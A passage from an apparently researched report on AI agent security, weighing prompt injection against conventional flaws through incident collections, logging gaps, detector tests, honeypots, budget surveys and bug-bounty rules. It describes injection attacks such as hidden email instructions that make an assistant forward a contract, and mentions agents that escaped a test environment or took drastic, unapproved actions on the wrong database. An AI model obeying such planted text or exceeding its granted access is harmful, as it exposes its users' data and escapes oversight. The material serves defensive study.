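Five incidents are too few to show which cause is typical. Wang and colleagues' full collection has 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an action chosen by an agent caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and it separates confirmed harm from demonstrations. Researchers demonstrated 89 of the incidents on real products, and 76 of those (85%) were prompt injections. Another 72 caused harm outside any test, and only two of those were prompt injections. Of the 72, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent typically did what the user had asked but acted on the wrong database, file or account, or did something drastic that a person should have had to approve.

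AI models assigned most of these labels. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and in 66 of them it agreed on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disagreements were mistakes in the same direction, at least 56 incidents would still have had no attacker.

The difference between demonstrations and harm may partly reflect how quickly models improve. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 published injection exploits against real products and tested them on five models, which caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Some exploits failed because the public reports left out details, such as an interface that loads images automatically. After the researchers revised eight of the exploits, mostly by restoring such details, between zero and four worked on each of the five models, and five worked on the older GPT-4.1-mini.

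The collection can't show how injection compares with conventional flaws, because it leaves out incidents caused by a company's own infrastructure. It would exclude Chat & Ask AI's exposed database, however many people that affected, and the stolen attachment in the email assistant, because neither resulted from an agent's decision to do something harmful. Including such cases would make prompt injection's share of confirmed harm even smaller than 2 in 72.

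*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes attacks on AI systems and people acting on bad AI output, and its 487 records show a similar gap. Five of the 285 weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated had harmed people, compared with 92 of the 110 attacks and attempts seen in real use. The definitions make such a difference likely, since responsible researchers try not to harm people. But a single list can mislead, because more than half of the records describe things that researchers showed to be possible. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have no obvious interest in understating the danger.

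Prompt injection fell outside the top ten in OWASP's count. But Invicti says that OWASP drew its 7,714 "incidents" from public vulnerability databases, so the count probably has the same limits as the advisories.

Some lists also include crimes in which AI was only the attacker's tool. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one such case from an OWASP report on AI incidents. Attackers breached Mexican government agencies, using Claude and ChatGPT to find and exploit weaknesses, and exposed about 150 GB of data. The case is a reason to fix conventional flaws, since AI makes them easier to exploit, but it doesn't show how often attackers manipulate AI products.

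The public record so far supports testing for conventional flaws and checking permissions before testing the model's resistance to manipulation. Few losses from prompt injection have been confirmed, while exposed databases, malicious components and agents with too much access have all caused damage without it. This conclusion is uncertain mainly because successful injections may go unnoticed or unreported.

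The 62 incidents without an attacker strengthen the case for testing permissions, because sending test requests straight to the email assistant's tool code covers honest mistakes as well as hostile emails. Wang and colleagues tested defences on some of their rebuilt incidents and found no harm in any session where a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions. But with confirmation, one model finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. Blocking transfers based on where the data came from also prevented all the harm in the standard tests and let most tasks finish. Attackers who adapted to this defence got past it in 3 of 62 sessions, all with the two models that were most easily manipulated.

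## Whether model-level attacks are rare or undetected

Prompt injection caused only two of the 72 harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection. An incident reaches such a collection only if someone notices the harm, works out the cause and makes it public. People who believe model-level attacks are already common argue that most of these attacks don't meet all three conditions, because a manipulated agent leaves fewer clues than an ordinary intruder.

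### The traces each attack leaves

Suppose an attacker wants a contract from a mailbox that an email assistant manages. If the attacker steals the password and logs in from a device and network the user has never used, the mail service records the login and may warn the user. The attacker could instead hide an instruction in text the assistant reads, and never log in. Seconds after the user asks for a summary, the assistant finds the contract and sends it from its usual server, under the user's valid account.

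| What an investigator wants to know | Stolen password | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened the contract | A session on an unfamiliar device | The assistant, acting for the user |
| What looks unusual | The device, place or time | The recipient, if anyone checks |
| Where the evidence of the cause is | The login records | The text of an email, which the assistant's log may omit |
| Whether the attack works again in a test | Yes, until someone changes the password | Only some of the time |

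Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, argues that if an injection causes an agent to misuse a tool it's allowed to use, the log records a normal, successful call with an authorised login.

The last row of the table can mislead even an investigator who finds the right email. If the investigator gives the email to the assistant again, the assistant may produce an ordinary summary, and the investigator may decide the email was harmless.

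The evidence of an attack on a model may be gone by the time anyone looks for it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 23 experts on what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. It warns that the text that manipulated an agent may exist only while the agent is running, so the log has to store everything the model read. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but doesn't specify what they must record about tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. An attacker who plants instructions in the memory a little at a time could go unnoticed for more than six months.

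### How a victim explains the result

The user's employer may find the contract in the sent folder and assume the user typed the wrong address. Someone who pays an invoice because of the false summary may assume the model made something up, as models do, and never check the email for white text. If the contract turns up at a competitor, the company may reset everyone's passwords and call it a data leak.

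Some incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection could be mistakes of this kind. Besides the two prompt injections, the 72 incidents include eight other attacks and 62 with no known attacker. If six of those 62 were injections, injections would be as common as the other attacks. There is no evidence that any were, and some have a good explanation without an attacker, such as Replit's use of one database for both development and the live site.

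In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) work through a case that shows how much effort it takes to find the cause of an incident. A user of GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that researches a question and writes a report, complains that one report contains false information. The analyst considers three explanations: the model made it up, someone manipulated a web page, or someone planted a bad document in the user's own collection. The log lists the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model, which is enough to rule out the first two.

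But the log doesn't show which part of the program loaded the bad document. The code has 1,895 places where outside content might enter, and clues from the log only reduce these to 1,518. Checking them by hand would take hours. Cai and colleagues built a tool that identified the correct place in each of eight attacks on five applications. The tool needs the application's source code and is designed for products in which ordinary code decides the order of the steps, so it doesn't cover the most autonomous agents.

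The analyst in this case also had a user who spotted the error. If the user had believed the report, nobody would have investigated.

Other tracing methods also depend on good records. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes how to trace a harmful action, such as a deleted file, back to the web page that contained the instruction. The method needs a log of the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, and every tool call and its result. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) points out a smaller gap. An agent may explain a bank transfer by citing "in-3", but the citation is useless as evidence unless the investigator can match that label to a particular record.

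Several parties may hold different parts of the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an example of an incident with five plausible causes, including prompt injection, a model update and weak controls on a tool. The company that runs the product has its logs, the model's provider can examine the model, and a regulator may see only inputs and outputs, so they can reach different conclusions about the same incident.

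### What organisations log

Microsoft keeps an audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the log lists the files Copilot opened and has a field for whether Microsoft detected an injection in one of them, but it leaves out the text of prompts and responses. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that Microsoft sends investigators to separate tools for that text.

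Soto explains in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that Microsoft deliberately left the text of prompts out of the logs, because prompts can contain private information and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could otherwise read everyone's. Investigators with special privileges can still retrieve the full text, so the evidence often exists, but someone has to suspect an attack before they look for it.

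For a time, Copilot's audit log could omit files that Copilot had read. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that this happened when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it. Pistachio, a security-training company, found the flaw in July 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) also describes the gap and says Microsoft closed it. Microsoft told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers, so companies may still be relying on incomplete records from before the fix.

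Pistachio describes only requests from a user, but an attacker could have tried putting the same request in a hidden instruction. The flaw would also have hidden a dishonest employee who used Copilot to copy files before leaving the company. Poor logs therefore make some conventional incidents harder to detect too, so the argument that model-level attacks are underdetected works only if poor logs hide them more than they hide conventional attacks.

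Surveys suggest that many organisations have poor records of what their agents do:

- TechIntelPro reports a survey by TrueFoundry of more than 200 enterprise AI leaders who run agents in live products. It found that 76% lack unified logging across models and agents.
- Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 21.1% of organisations can't account for agents that employees use without permission. The sample was 750 enterprise leaders, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Organisations lose sight of employee AI use, report finds*.
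- SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners, and more than half said that no formal frameworks exist for auditing AI.

IDC (2026), a market research firm, goes further and says that there is often no record of what an agent did. None of these figures measures the share of organisations that store both what their agents read and which tools they called. A company without "unified" logging might still have complete logs in several places. TrueFoundry and AvePoint, which commissioned the Osterman survey, also sell products for managing AI.

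The SANS survey also found that 78% of organisations had confirmed or suspected "AI-enabled attacks" in the past year. These are attacks in which criminals use AI, for example to write phishing emails, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers target AI products.

### How well detectors find injections

A company can also use detectors to screen each email or web page for injections before the agent reads it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on text that agents would read in two simulated workplaces. Liu set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, then counted how many injections it caught.

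The detectors caught between 0.5% and 82.2% of injections in AgentDojo, a simulation of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The best one, from Horizon-Labs, also caught every injection in the second simulation, which covers customer service. PIGuard caught 95.1% on an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on examples from the older benchmark, so a company that chose it for the 95% score would get very little protection.

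Many detectors also raised far too many false alarms at their default settings. PIGuard rated the message "Password updated." as certain to be an attack, and its false alarms would have stopped about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks. Across all the detectors, the share of harmless text wrongly flagged ranged from zero to over 90%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's assistants read 10,000 emails a day and one is hostile. At that rate, the best detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day and catch the hostile email 82% of the time. Staff would check more than 120 alerts for each attack they found, and would probably stop checking carefully.

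All of Liu's attacks came from fixed lists, so detectors would do worse against an attacker who adapted to them. A 10% detection rate is therefore believable for a company with a poor detector or none. But the results also show that a well-chosen detector can catch most familiar kinds of attack, so companies that use one should be finding injections if they are common.

### What detection does to the count

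Suppose public records contain 90 conventional incidents and 10 model-level ones. If 60% of conventional incidents and 10% of model-level ones reach the records, the true numbers are 150 (90 ÷ 0.6) and 100 (10 ÷ 0.1). Conventional incidents are still more common, but by three to two instead of nine to one. The two kinds would be equally common if only about 6.7% of model-level incidents reached the records, one ninth of the rate for conventional ones.

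When detection is this low, small changes in the assumed rate greatly change the estimated number of incidents. The 10 recorded incidents would represent 200 real ones at a 5% detection rate, but only 33 at 30%. The recorded count also varies by chance, so a year with 10 recorded incidents could easily have had 5 or 18.

"Detection" here includes every step from the attack to the public record, and the attack doesn't have to be invisible for the rate to be low. These invented figures give the same totals:

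| Step | Conventional | Model-level |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices the harm | 75% | 50% |
| An investigator identifies the cause | 100% | 25% |
| Someone makes the incident public | 80% | 80% |
| All three | 60% | 10% |

In this example, victims notice 50 of every 100 model-level incidents, and investigators correctly identify the cause of only a quarter of those 50. They misidentify the cause of about 38, of which about 30 become public. If all 30 are recorded as conventional breaches, only 60 of the 90 recorded conventional incidents are genuine. Since 60% of conventional incidents are detected and made public, their true number is then 100, the same as the number of model-level ones. So if investigators often mistake injections for ordinary breaches, the two kinds could be equally common with a model-level detection rate one sixth of the conventional rate, rather than one ninth.

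Nobody has measured these rates for real incidents. The calculation shows how large the difference in detection would have to be, but it is not evidence that the difference is that large.

### What Cobalt's respondents reported

In Cobalt's 2026 survey of 450 security professionals, about one in five said their organisation had experienced an LLM security incident in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, which leaves about 43% who said it had not. The true share could therefore be from about 20% to 57%, even if everyone who gave a definite answer was right.

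One in five of the 450 respondents is about 90 people, more than the 72 harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues found in almost two years of public reports. This suggests that companies know about many incidents they never publish. But Cobalt's announcement doesn't define "LLM security incident", so respondents may have counted incidents that aren't model-level attacks, such as an employee pasting confidential data into a chatbot or the theft of a key for a model provider's service.

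The 18% who were unsure may work at organisations that can't detect these attacks, or they may not work on their company's AI products. Asking the same respondents about conventional breaches would help show which, because a similar share might be unsure about those breaches too.

### Reasons to doubt a large hidden number

Theft and fraud usually have effects that someone notices, whatever the method. A customer complains about a missing payment, or stolen records appear for sale. The victim may get the cause wrong, but a bank that lost money through many payment agents would have good reason to find out what the agents had in common. Copied data is easier to miss because the original is still there, so this argument is stronger for fraud than for spying.

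Large campaigns are also hard to hide. If each victim has only a 1% chance of recognising an injection, there's about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 victims will. Once someone has found the hostile email, a mail provider can search for the same text in other mailboxes. Attacks on a few carefully chosen targets could therefore go undetected much more easily than a criminal business that sends the same injection to thousands of people.

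Many people are also looking for attacks on models. Security companies get publicity from finding a new kind of attack, and they have published many demonstrations and reported many advertisements for criminal tools. Their searches of public web pages found mostly crude attempts. Pustozerova and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, before agents had access to so many mailboxes and payment systems.

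The claim that model-level attacks go undetected can't be tested if its supporters treat a high count as proof that attacks are common and a low count as proof that they are hidden. The same reasoning could be used to argue for any attack that nobody has ever seen. For the claim to be useful, its supporters have to predict what people will find when they look in the right place with better tools.

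### Decoys and searches of old records

Honeypots are one way to check for undetected attacks on models. A honeypot is a fake system with no legitimate users, so its owner can study everything strangers do to it. If attackers already prefer to manipulate models, honeypots that imitate AI systems should record them trying.

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own server. They recorded 290,887 interactions in 84 days, about 79% of which were only requests for the server's list of models or software version. Most of the prompts were simple tests such as arithmetic. Some visitors tried to extract earlier messages or system prompts, while others tried conventional attacks, such as reading password files and installing cryptocurrency miners. One visitor both probed for software flaws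 and tried to create a model with a built-in instruction to send user data to an outside address.

In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) imitated a wider range of AI services on one server for eight weeks and received 24,192 requests. Of these, 601 carried a program for stealing passwords and keys. The senders tried to run it through a connection-testing feature, which on a real server would execute any command they supplied. This is a conventional attack, built to be hard to notice by returning the stolen data inside a normal-looking reply. The researchers also created fake keys for attackers to steal, but nobody used one.

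In October 2026, the security company Sekoia described a decoy server with an AI agent running on Flowise, a platform for connecting models to data and tools. One attacker got in by conventional means, stole the server's credentials, and also tried to use the agent to help attack other targets. A single case shows little about how common such attacks are.

These results suggest that attackers mostly use conventional methods, but only against servers that anyone can reach from the internet. The first two decoys had no model behind them, so they could not have recorded a successful attack on one. None of the three tested the situation that matters most for the email assistant, in which an agent reads mail from strangers on behalf of a user.

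A better experiment would use 1,000 decoy mailboxes that look like those of finance staff. Researchers could give half of them an AI assistant and put a fake password in every one. If attackers used passwords from the mailboxes with assistants much more often than passwords from the others, and the login records showed no intruder, prompt injection would be the likely cause.

Developers can also put decoys inside a real agent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes fake tools with names such as "admin_shell", which no ordinary task requires. It treats any call to one as a confirmed injection, but this is too strong, because a model stuck on a task may try a powerful-looking tool without any attacker, just as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment exploited real weaknesses. The decoy would also miss the forwarded inbox attack, in which the assistant uses only its normal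 search and send tools.

A mail provider could get an answer sooner by searching stored messages for hidden instructions, then checking whether an assistant read each one and what it did next. Microsoft's log already has a field for detected injections. Such a search could start there, but the field would not include injections the detector missed.

Companies could also re-examine incidents that they blamed on the model. If investigators examined a random 100 of these, with complete logs, and found no hostile text, injections would probably account for no more than about 3% of such incidents. If they found it in 20, the existing counts would be badly wrong.

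## How organisations divide testing and money

Companies have to decide what to test before anyone knows how many injections go unnoticed. Several surveys of security executives from the past year covered budgets for AI, but none covered how tester-days are divided between conventional flaws and model-level attacks. The remaining evidence is indirect: which systems companies test, who tests them, and what companies pay outsiders for each kind of report.

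### What large American firms spend on tests

The most detailed figures come from Pentera (2026), a company that sells automated security testing. In December 2025 it commissioned a survey of 300 executives at US firms with at least 3,000 employees. The average firm spent $2.48 million a year on cybersecurity, including about $300,000 (12%) on penetration tests. In Pentera's averages, that share falls from 13% at the smallest firms to under 11% at those with 10,000 or more employees, though Pentera describes it as stable across firm sizes.

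The total leaves out salaries, so a firm that employs its own testers may appear to spend less on testing than one that hires the same people from outside.

Only 1% of the firms, or about three, had a separate budget for AI security. Another 78% paid for it from broader budgets, such as those for cloud or application security, and 21% had no AI security budget but expected to add one within a year. Most of these firms therefore have no budget line showing what they spend on AI security, let alone on one kind of attack.

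Pentera also asked what firms target in penetration tests. AI systems ranked ninth out of ten targets, at 52%, while the top eight ranged from 67% to 77%. But when Pentera asked which AI-related threats firms include in their attack exercises, only 4% said they had added none.

These answers seem inconsistent. Part of the explanation is that the most common threat firms test for, at 72%, is phishing written by AI. Those tests target employees, so a firm can run them without having an AI product. However, about 68% of firms said they test for prompt injection, which does require an AI product. At least 16% of firms must therefore test for prompt injection without including their AI systems in penetration tests. They may do it in red-team exercises, which imitate a whole attack and are often separate from penetration tests. Some executives may also have answered imprecisely, since the survey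 took about eight minutes on average.

About 68% of firms also test for AI accounts with excessive permissions or bad settings, the same share as test for prompt injection. This is the survey's closest comparison of the two kinds of testing, but it measures only whether firms do each kind, so a firm that tries hostile prompts for an afternoon counts the same as one that does so for a month.

### Insurers and the shortage of expertise

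In the same survey, 44% of executives said their cyber insurer requires proof that the firm has had its AI systems penetration-tested, and 52% said it doesn't. Elsewhere in its report, Pentera wrongly treats the first figure as 44% of insurers, though many of the firms could share an insurer.

Such a requirement can affect security spending. In Pentera's survey, 48% of the executives said they had adopted at least one security product because an insurer demanded it. But Pentera didn't ask what insurers accept as proof of testing. If a report on the login page and cloud hosting is enough, the requirement gets AI products tested without encouraging companies to test attacks on the model, such as hostile emails.

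Pentera asked executives to pick their two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half cited a lack of expertise, 48% cited not knowing where their firm uses AI, 30% cited testing methods that are still unclear, and only 17% cited budget. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) found that 58% of respondents consider security budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. The two results are compatible because an executive who considers the budget insufficient may still rank two other barriers higher.

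A lack of expertise in attacking models probably pushes testing towards conventional flaws, whether or not those flaws deserve priority. A firm whose testers have spent ten years on web applications can start testing how the email assistant handles file numbers immediately, but it would have to train or hire someone to attack the model.

### What 6% of a budget would buy

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, published the only one of these surveys to estimate the share of security budgets spent on "AI-agent risk". In February 2026, it surveyed 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI at large organisations worldwide. They put the share at about 6% on average. One in ten organisations didn't track this spending separately.

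The 6% seems very low given that 97% of the same leaders expected a serious security or fraud incident involving AI agents within a year. Arkose Labs counted attacks by other people's agents as well as trouble with a company's own, so the share spent on protecting a company's own agents could be well under 6%. For example, a criminal who uses an agent to open thousands of fake accounts at a bank hasn't manipulated the bank's AI, and the bank needs better fraud checks.

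Most of the answers were probably estimates too. If the organisations were like Pentera's firms, hardly any had a separate AI budget to take the number from.

None of these surveys gives the price of an AI test, but invented day rates allow a rough estimate. At $2,000 per tester-day, the average firm's $300,000 would buy 150 days a year for all its systems. If 6% of those days went on AI agents, the firm would have nine, slightly fewer than the ten that the maker of the email assistant bought for one product. At $1,500 a day, it would have 12. The 6% is a share of the whole security budget, and the share of the testing budget may well be different. Still, a large firm with several agents could easily have too few days to test each of them properly for either kind of attack.

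### Protecting AI and buying AI for defence

In March 2026 the market research firm ETR (2026) announced that protection for language models and generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the "top cybersecurity budget priority". ETR surveyed 517 technology leaders who work on security, and 59% planned to spend more on this category, the largest share for any category. The ranking is based on the share of respondents planning an increase, so a small budget that doubles counts the same as a large one that rises by a few per cent. Identity security, which controls who can log in and what they can reach, was still the highest priority overall.

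Money for protecting AI may not go towards defending against model-level attacks either. ETR's respondents considered data security and access management the most important layers for protecting generative AI. Asked about data protection, they most often said the hardest problem was keeping sensitive data out of prompts, which largely concerns what employees paste into chatbots. In Pentera's survey, 75% of executives used ordinary security tools to protect their AI systems, and 11% had tools designed specifically for AI.

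Companies also spend separately on AI that helps them defend themselves, for example by sorting through security alerts. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a separate group of 57 security leaders who answered questions alongside the SANS survey of practitioners. Over the past year, 63% had shifted their priorities towards using AI for defence and 16% towards protection against AI-enabled threats. Neither answer covers attacks on a company's own AI products. Backslash, a security company, sponsored the survey.

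"AI red teaming" has the same ambiguity, since it can mean attacking an AI system or using AI to attack anything. The 61% of SANS practitioners who use AI in red-team work are using AI to attack. Asked about their role in governing AI, 30% said they carry out AI security assessments and penetration tests, which is closer to the testing that matters for the email assistant.

| Survey result | What the money or effort is for |
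|---|---|
| Pentera: 1% have a separate AI security budget | Protecting the company's own AI |
| Arkose Labs: about 6% of security budgets | The company's own agents and attackers' agents together |
| ETR: 59% plan to spend more | Protecting generative AI, including from careless employees |
| Bromiley: 63% of leaders shifted priority | Using AI as a defensive tool |
| Bromiley: 61% of practitioners use AI in red-team work | Using AI to test any system |

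BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) separates these purposes more carefully, treating security for AI, AI for security and AI-enabled threats as three subjects. The consultancy surveyed 302 security leaders with the expert network GLG in March 2026. Cloud and container security topped BCG's ranking of where companies expect to spend more, but the ranking has no line for protecting AI systems or for penetration tests. ETR ranked AI protection first, so a reader who saw only one of the two rankings would get a misleading idea of what companies are buying.

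BCG asked companies which controls they use to protect AI and reports that fewer than 20% had adopted prompt-injection detection. Only 70 people answered that question, so that is fewer than 14 companies. Companies with seven or more controls reported less harm from AI-related threats, but there were only 18 of them, and a company that can run seven AI controls probably has better security in general.

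### Who does the testing

Companies disagree about who should write the scope of a test. In Pentera's survey, 56% of respondents said several teams share responsibility for AI security, 20% gave it to the security team and 16% to the IT or infrastructure team. When Arkose Labs asked who deals with AI-agent risk from day to day, 45% named the security team and 35% said several teams share the work. If the IT team writes the scope for the email assistant, it may list the servers and leave out the prompts, while the people who built the AI may do the opposite.

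Microsoft gives both kinds of testing to one team. Its AI red team found the FFmpeg flaw and also carried out the prompt injection that sent out private data. This arrangement suits attacks that combine both kinds of flaw, but it requires a team with both sets of skills, which half of the executives Pentera surveyed would struggle to assemble.

OpenAI separates the two kinds of work, at least for reports from outsiders. In March it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hijacked agents, alongside its existing bounty for security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Each programme has its own team to sort the reports. If the email assistant were an OpenAI product, the stolen attachment would go to the security team and the forwarded inbox to the safety team. The teams can pass reports to each other, which matters because an outsider who sees only the result of an attack may not know which kind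 it was. This does not show how OpenAI organises its own testers, who may work together.

Anthropic brings in outside specialists to attack its models. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes how people apply through HackerOne and, if accepted, get free access to a version of the company's latest model with the safeguards on. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many different harmful requests, and Anthropic gives them a set of dangerous biology questions to try it on. Anyone who finds a conventional flaw has to report it through a separate channel. This approach lets a company quickly get expertise it lacks, but specialists with such a narrow task won't notice much else.

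These arrangements can overlap. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI also plans a security sprint with outside researchers.

### What companies pay outsiders to find

Bug-bounty rules show what a company will pay for each kind of report. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot and pays up to $30,000 for code injection, $20,000 for improper access control and $12,000 for information disclosure. It pays up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category for attacks that change a model's response, and the same for cross-site scripting.

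When a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest award among them. Someone who uses prompt injection to make Copilot run code on Microsoft's servers can claim up to $30,000 for code injection. The award depends mostly on what the attack achieves. Thacker similarly thinks reports should be named for their effect.

Microsoft usually pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or for extracting the system prompt, so the user who got NVISO's example chatbot to reveal its prompt would have earned nothing under that policy.

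Google uses a similar test. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, one of its examples of a qualifying bug is an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, which is nearly the same as the forwarded inbox example. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google now lists rewards for security flaws and for abuse of its AI in a single table, so researchers don't have to decide which kind they have found.

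OpenAI's two programmes have very different maximum rewards. Its safety bounty paid up to $7,500 when it opened, SecurityWeek reports. In November 2026 the company raised the top reward in its bug bounty to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is about 23 times the safety bounty's original maximum, although very few reports will earn it.

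OpenAI also requires that an injection work at least half the time. The rule spares its staff from trying to investigate attacks they can't reproduce, but it excludes an injection that works 40% of the time, which could do a lot of damage if an attacker sent it to many users.

0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, also buys injections that work on other companies' products. Its *Program Scope* lists payments of $1,000 to $5,000 for making an application disclose data it shouldn't.

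If each company applied its rules to the email assistant, the three attacks might earn this:

| Attack | Microsoft | OpenAI | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen attachment | Up to $20,000, as improper access control | A reward from the security bounty | Probably nothing, since no model is involved |
| False summary | Up to $8,000, unless Microsoft calls it a content problem | Probably nothing, unless it causes material harm | A reward under its separate rules for models |
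| Forwarded inbox | Up to $12,000, as information disclosure | Up to $7,500, if it works at least half the time | $1,000 to $5,000 |

Companies pay much more for some model-level attacks. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI doubled its own reward to $50,000 in July 2026. Both companies want to stop people from using their models to get help with biological weapons. The attacker there is the user, so these rewards are of little help to someone deciding how to protect a mailbox from strangers.

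Responsibility also affects what companies pay for. Anthropic says in its HackerOne rules that its coding agent, Claude Code, can change files without asking if the user turns on a certain mode, and that other software may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility and doesn't treat it as a vulnerability. A business that deploys the agent still has to test for it, because an attacker can exploit it regardless of who is responsible.

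### Reading the payments

Total payments favour conventional flaws more than the price lists do. Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts all of Google's AI-related payments to date at $890,000, about 5% of that one year's total. Chrome alone earned researchers $3.7 million. But Google's dedicated AI programme opened only in October 2025, and researchers have had many more years to learn how to attack a browser.

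Google's invitation-only hacking events allow a slightly fairer comparison, because each brought researchers together for a limited time. Dividing the rewards by the number of reports gives these averages:

| Event in 2025 | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Tokyo | More than 70 | More than $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Cloud, Sunnyvale | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
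| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| AI, Android, cloud and others, Mexico City | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

The AI reports earned less than half as much as the cloud reports but slightly more than those from the other two events. On these figures, Google pays unusually well for cloud flaws rather than unusually little for AI flaws. Google gives no breakdown, but some of the reports from Tokyo presumably described conventional flaws in AI products.

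Rewards can also change for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a flaw is. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google cut its standard rewards for Chrome because AI tools had made it easy to write long reports of little value. Rewards for prompt injections may be low for a similar reason, since anyone who can write an email can look for one. Microsoft also tends not to pay for types of flaw that it already knows about and is trying to fix across its products. A company could therefore pay outsiders very little for reporting a well-known weakness that it cannot patch, even if that weakness is its biggest worry.

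Bounties also don't show what a company's own staff work on. For example, OpenAI may pay outsiders less for prompt injections because its own automated attacker already finds them.

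## Choosing a split for a particular product

The maker of the email assistant can learn more about how to split its testing from its own product than from other companies' budgets and price lists, which contain no ratio it can copy. This is because the value of attacking a model depends mostly on what that model can read and do.

### Four questions about the product

Three of the questions come from Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. This kind of theft doesn't work if any one of the three is missing.

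**Does the model read content from strangers?** The email assistant does. Other sources are easier to miss, such as calendar invitations, uploaded CVs, file names and the pages that a search tool returns. If strangers can't get text to the model, only its users can manipulate it, and most of them would gain nothing by doing so, although a customer who wants an undeserved refund would.

Whether a product can reach private data depends on the login that the developer gave its tools, which may allow far more access than the product needs. For example, an assistant that summarises this morning's mail may be able to search ten years of it.

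**Can it act, or send data outward?** Willison asks only about sending data, which includes making any web request, because the essay is about data theft. A tester also has to ask about other actions, since an agent that can delete files or approve refunds can do harm without access to any private data. The false summary can do harm even if the product uses no tools.

**Does a person approve the product's actions?** Approval helps only if the person can see where a message is going and what is attached, and has time to look. An employee who gets 200 requests a day will soon click "accept" out of habit.

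Willison lists 17 products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to GitLab's chatbot in mid-2025, in which researchers had demonstrated data theft of this kind. The vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. So a company can often change its answer to the third question, even if it can't stop the model from following strangers' instructions.

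However, customers can change the answers too. Willison warns that people who connect tools from different makers may combine the three ingredients themselves, and no single vendor can prevent it. One connector for GitHub, a site where developers share code, had all three. It could read comments that anyone can post, open private code, and publish changes that outsiders can see. If the email assistant lets customers add their own connectors, its testers should try it with the riskiest ones that customers are likely to add.

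For a chatbot that answers questions from a company's own public documents, the answer to the first three questions is "no", so approval hardly matters. For the email assistant, the answer to all three is "yes", and it sends mail without asking for approval.

### A formula for dividing the days

A simple formula can turn such answers into days. For each kind of testing:

loss avoided = V·f·(1 − e^(−t/τ))

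- V is the expected loss from the flaws that testers could find, if nobody looks for them. For example, a 10% chance of an incident that costs $1 million adds $100,000.
- f is the fix rate.
- t is the number of tester-days.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the number of days testers need to find 63% of those flaws, weighted by the loss each would cause.

The 63% figure comes from assuming that testers find the same fraction of the remaining problems each day, so they find fewer as testing goes on. They have found 63% after τ days (1 − e^(−1)), 86% after 2τ and 95% after 3τ.

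A company can estimate τ from the dates in old test reports. If testers found five serious flaws in the first four days and two in the next four, the rate fell to 40% of its earlier level, which gives a τ of about 4.4 days. With so few flaws, this is only a rough estimate.

The value of one more day is roughly (V·f/τ)·e^(−t/τ), which falls as t grows. If another day of conventional testing would avoid $5,000 of losses and another day of testing with hostile emails would avoid $2,000, the company should move days to conventional testing until the two values are equal. If they never become equal, all the days should go to the kind of testing with the higher value.

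### Twenty days for two products

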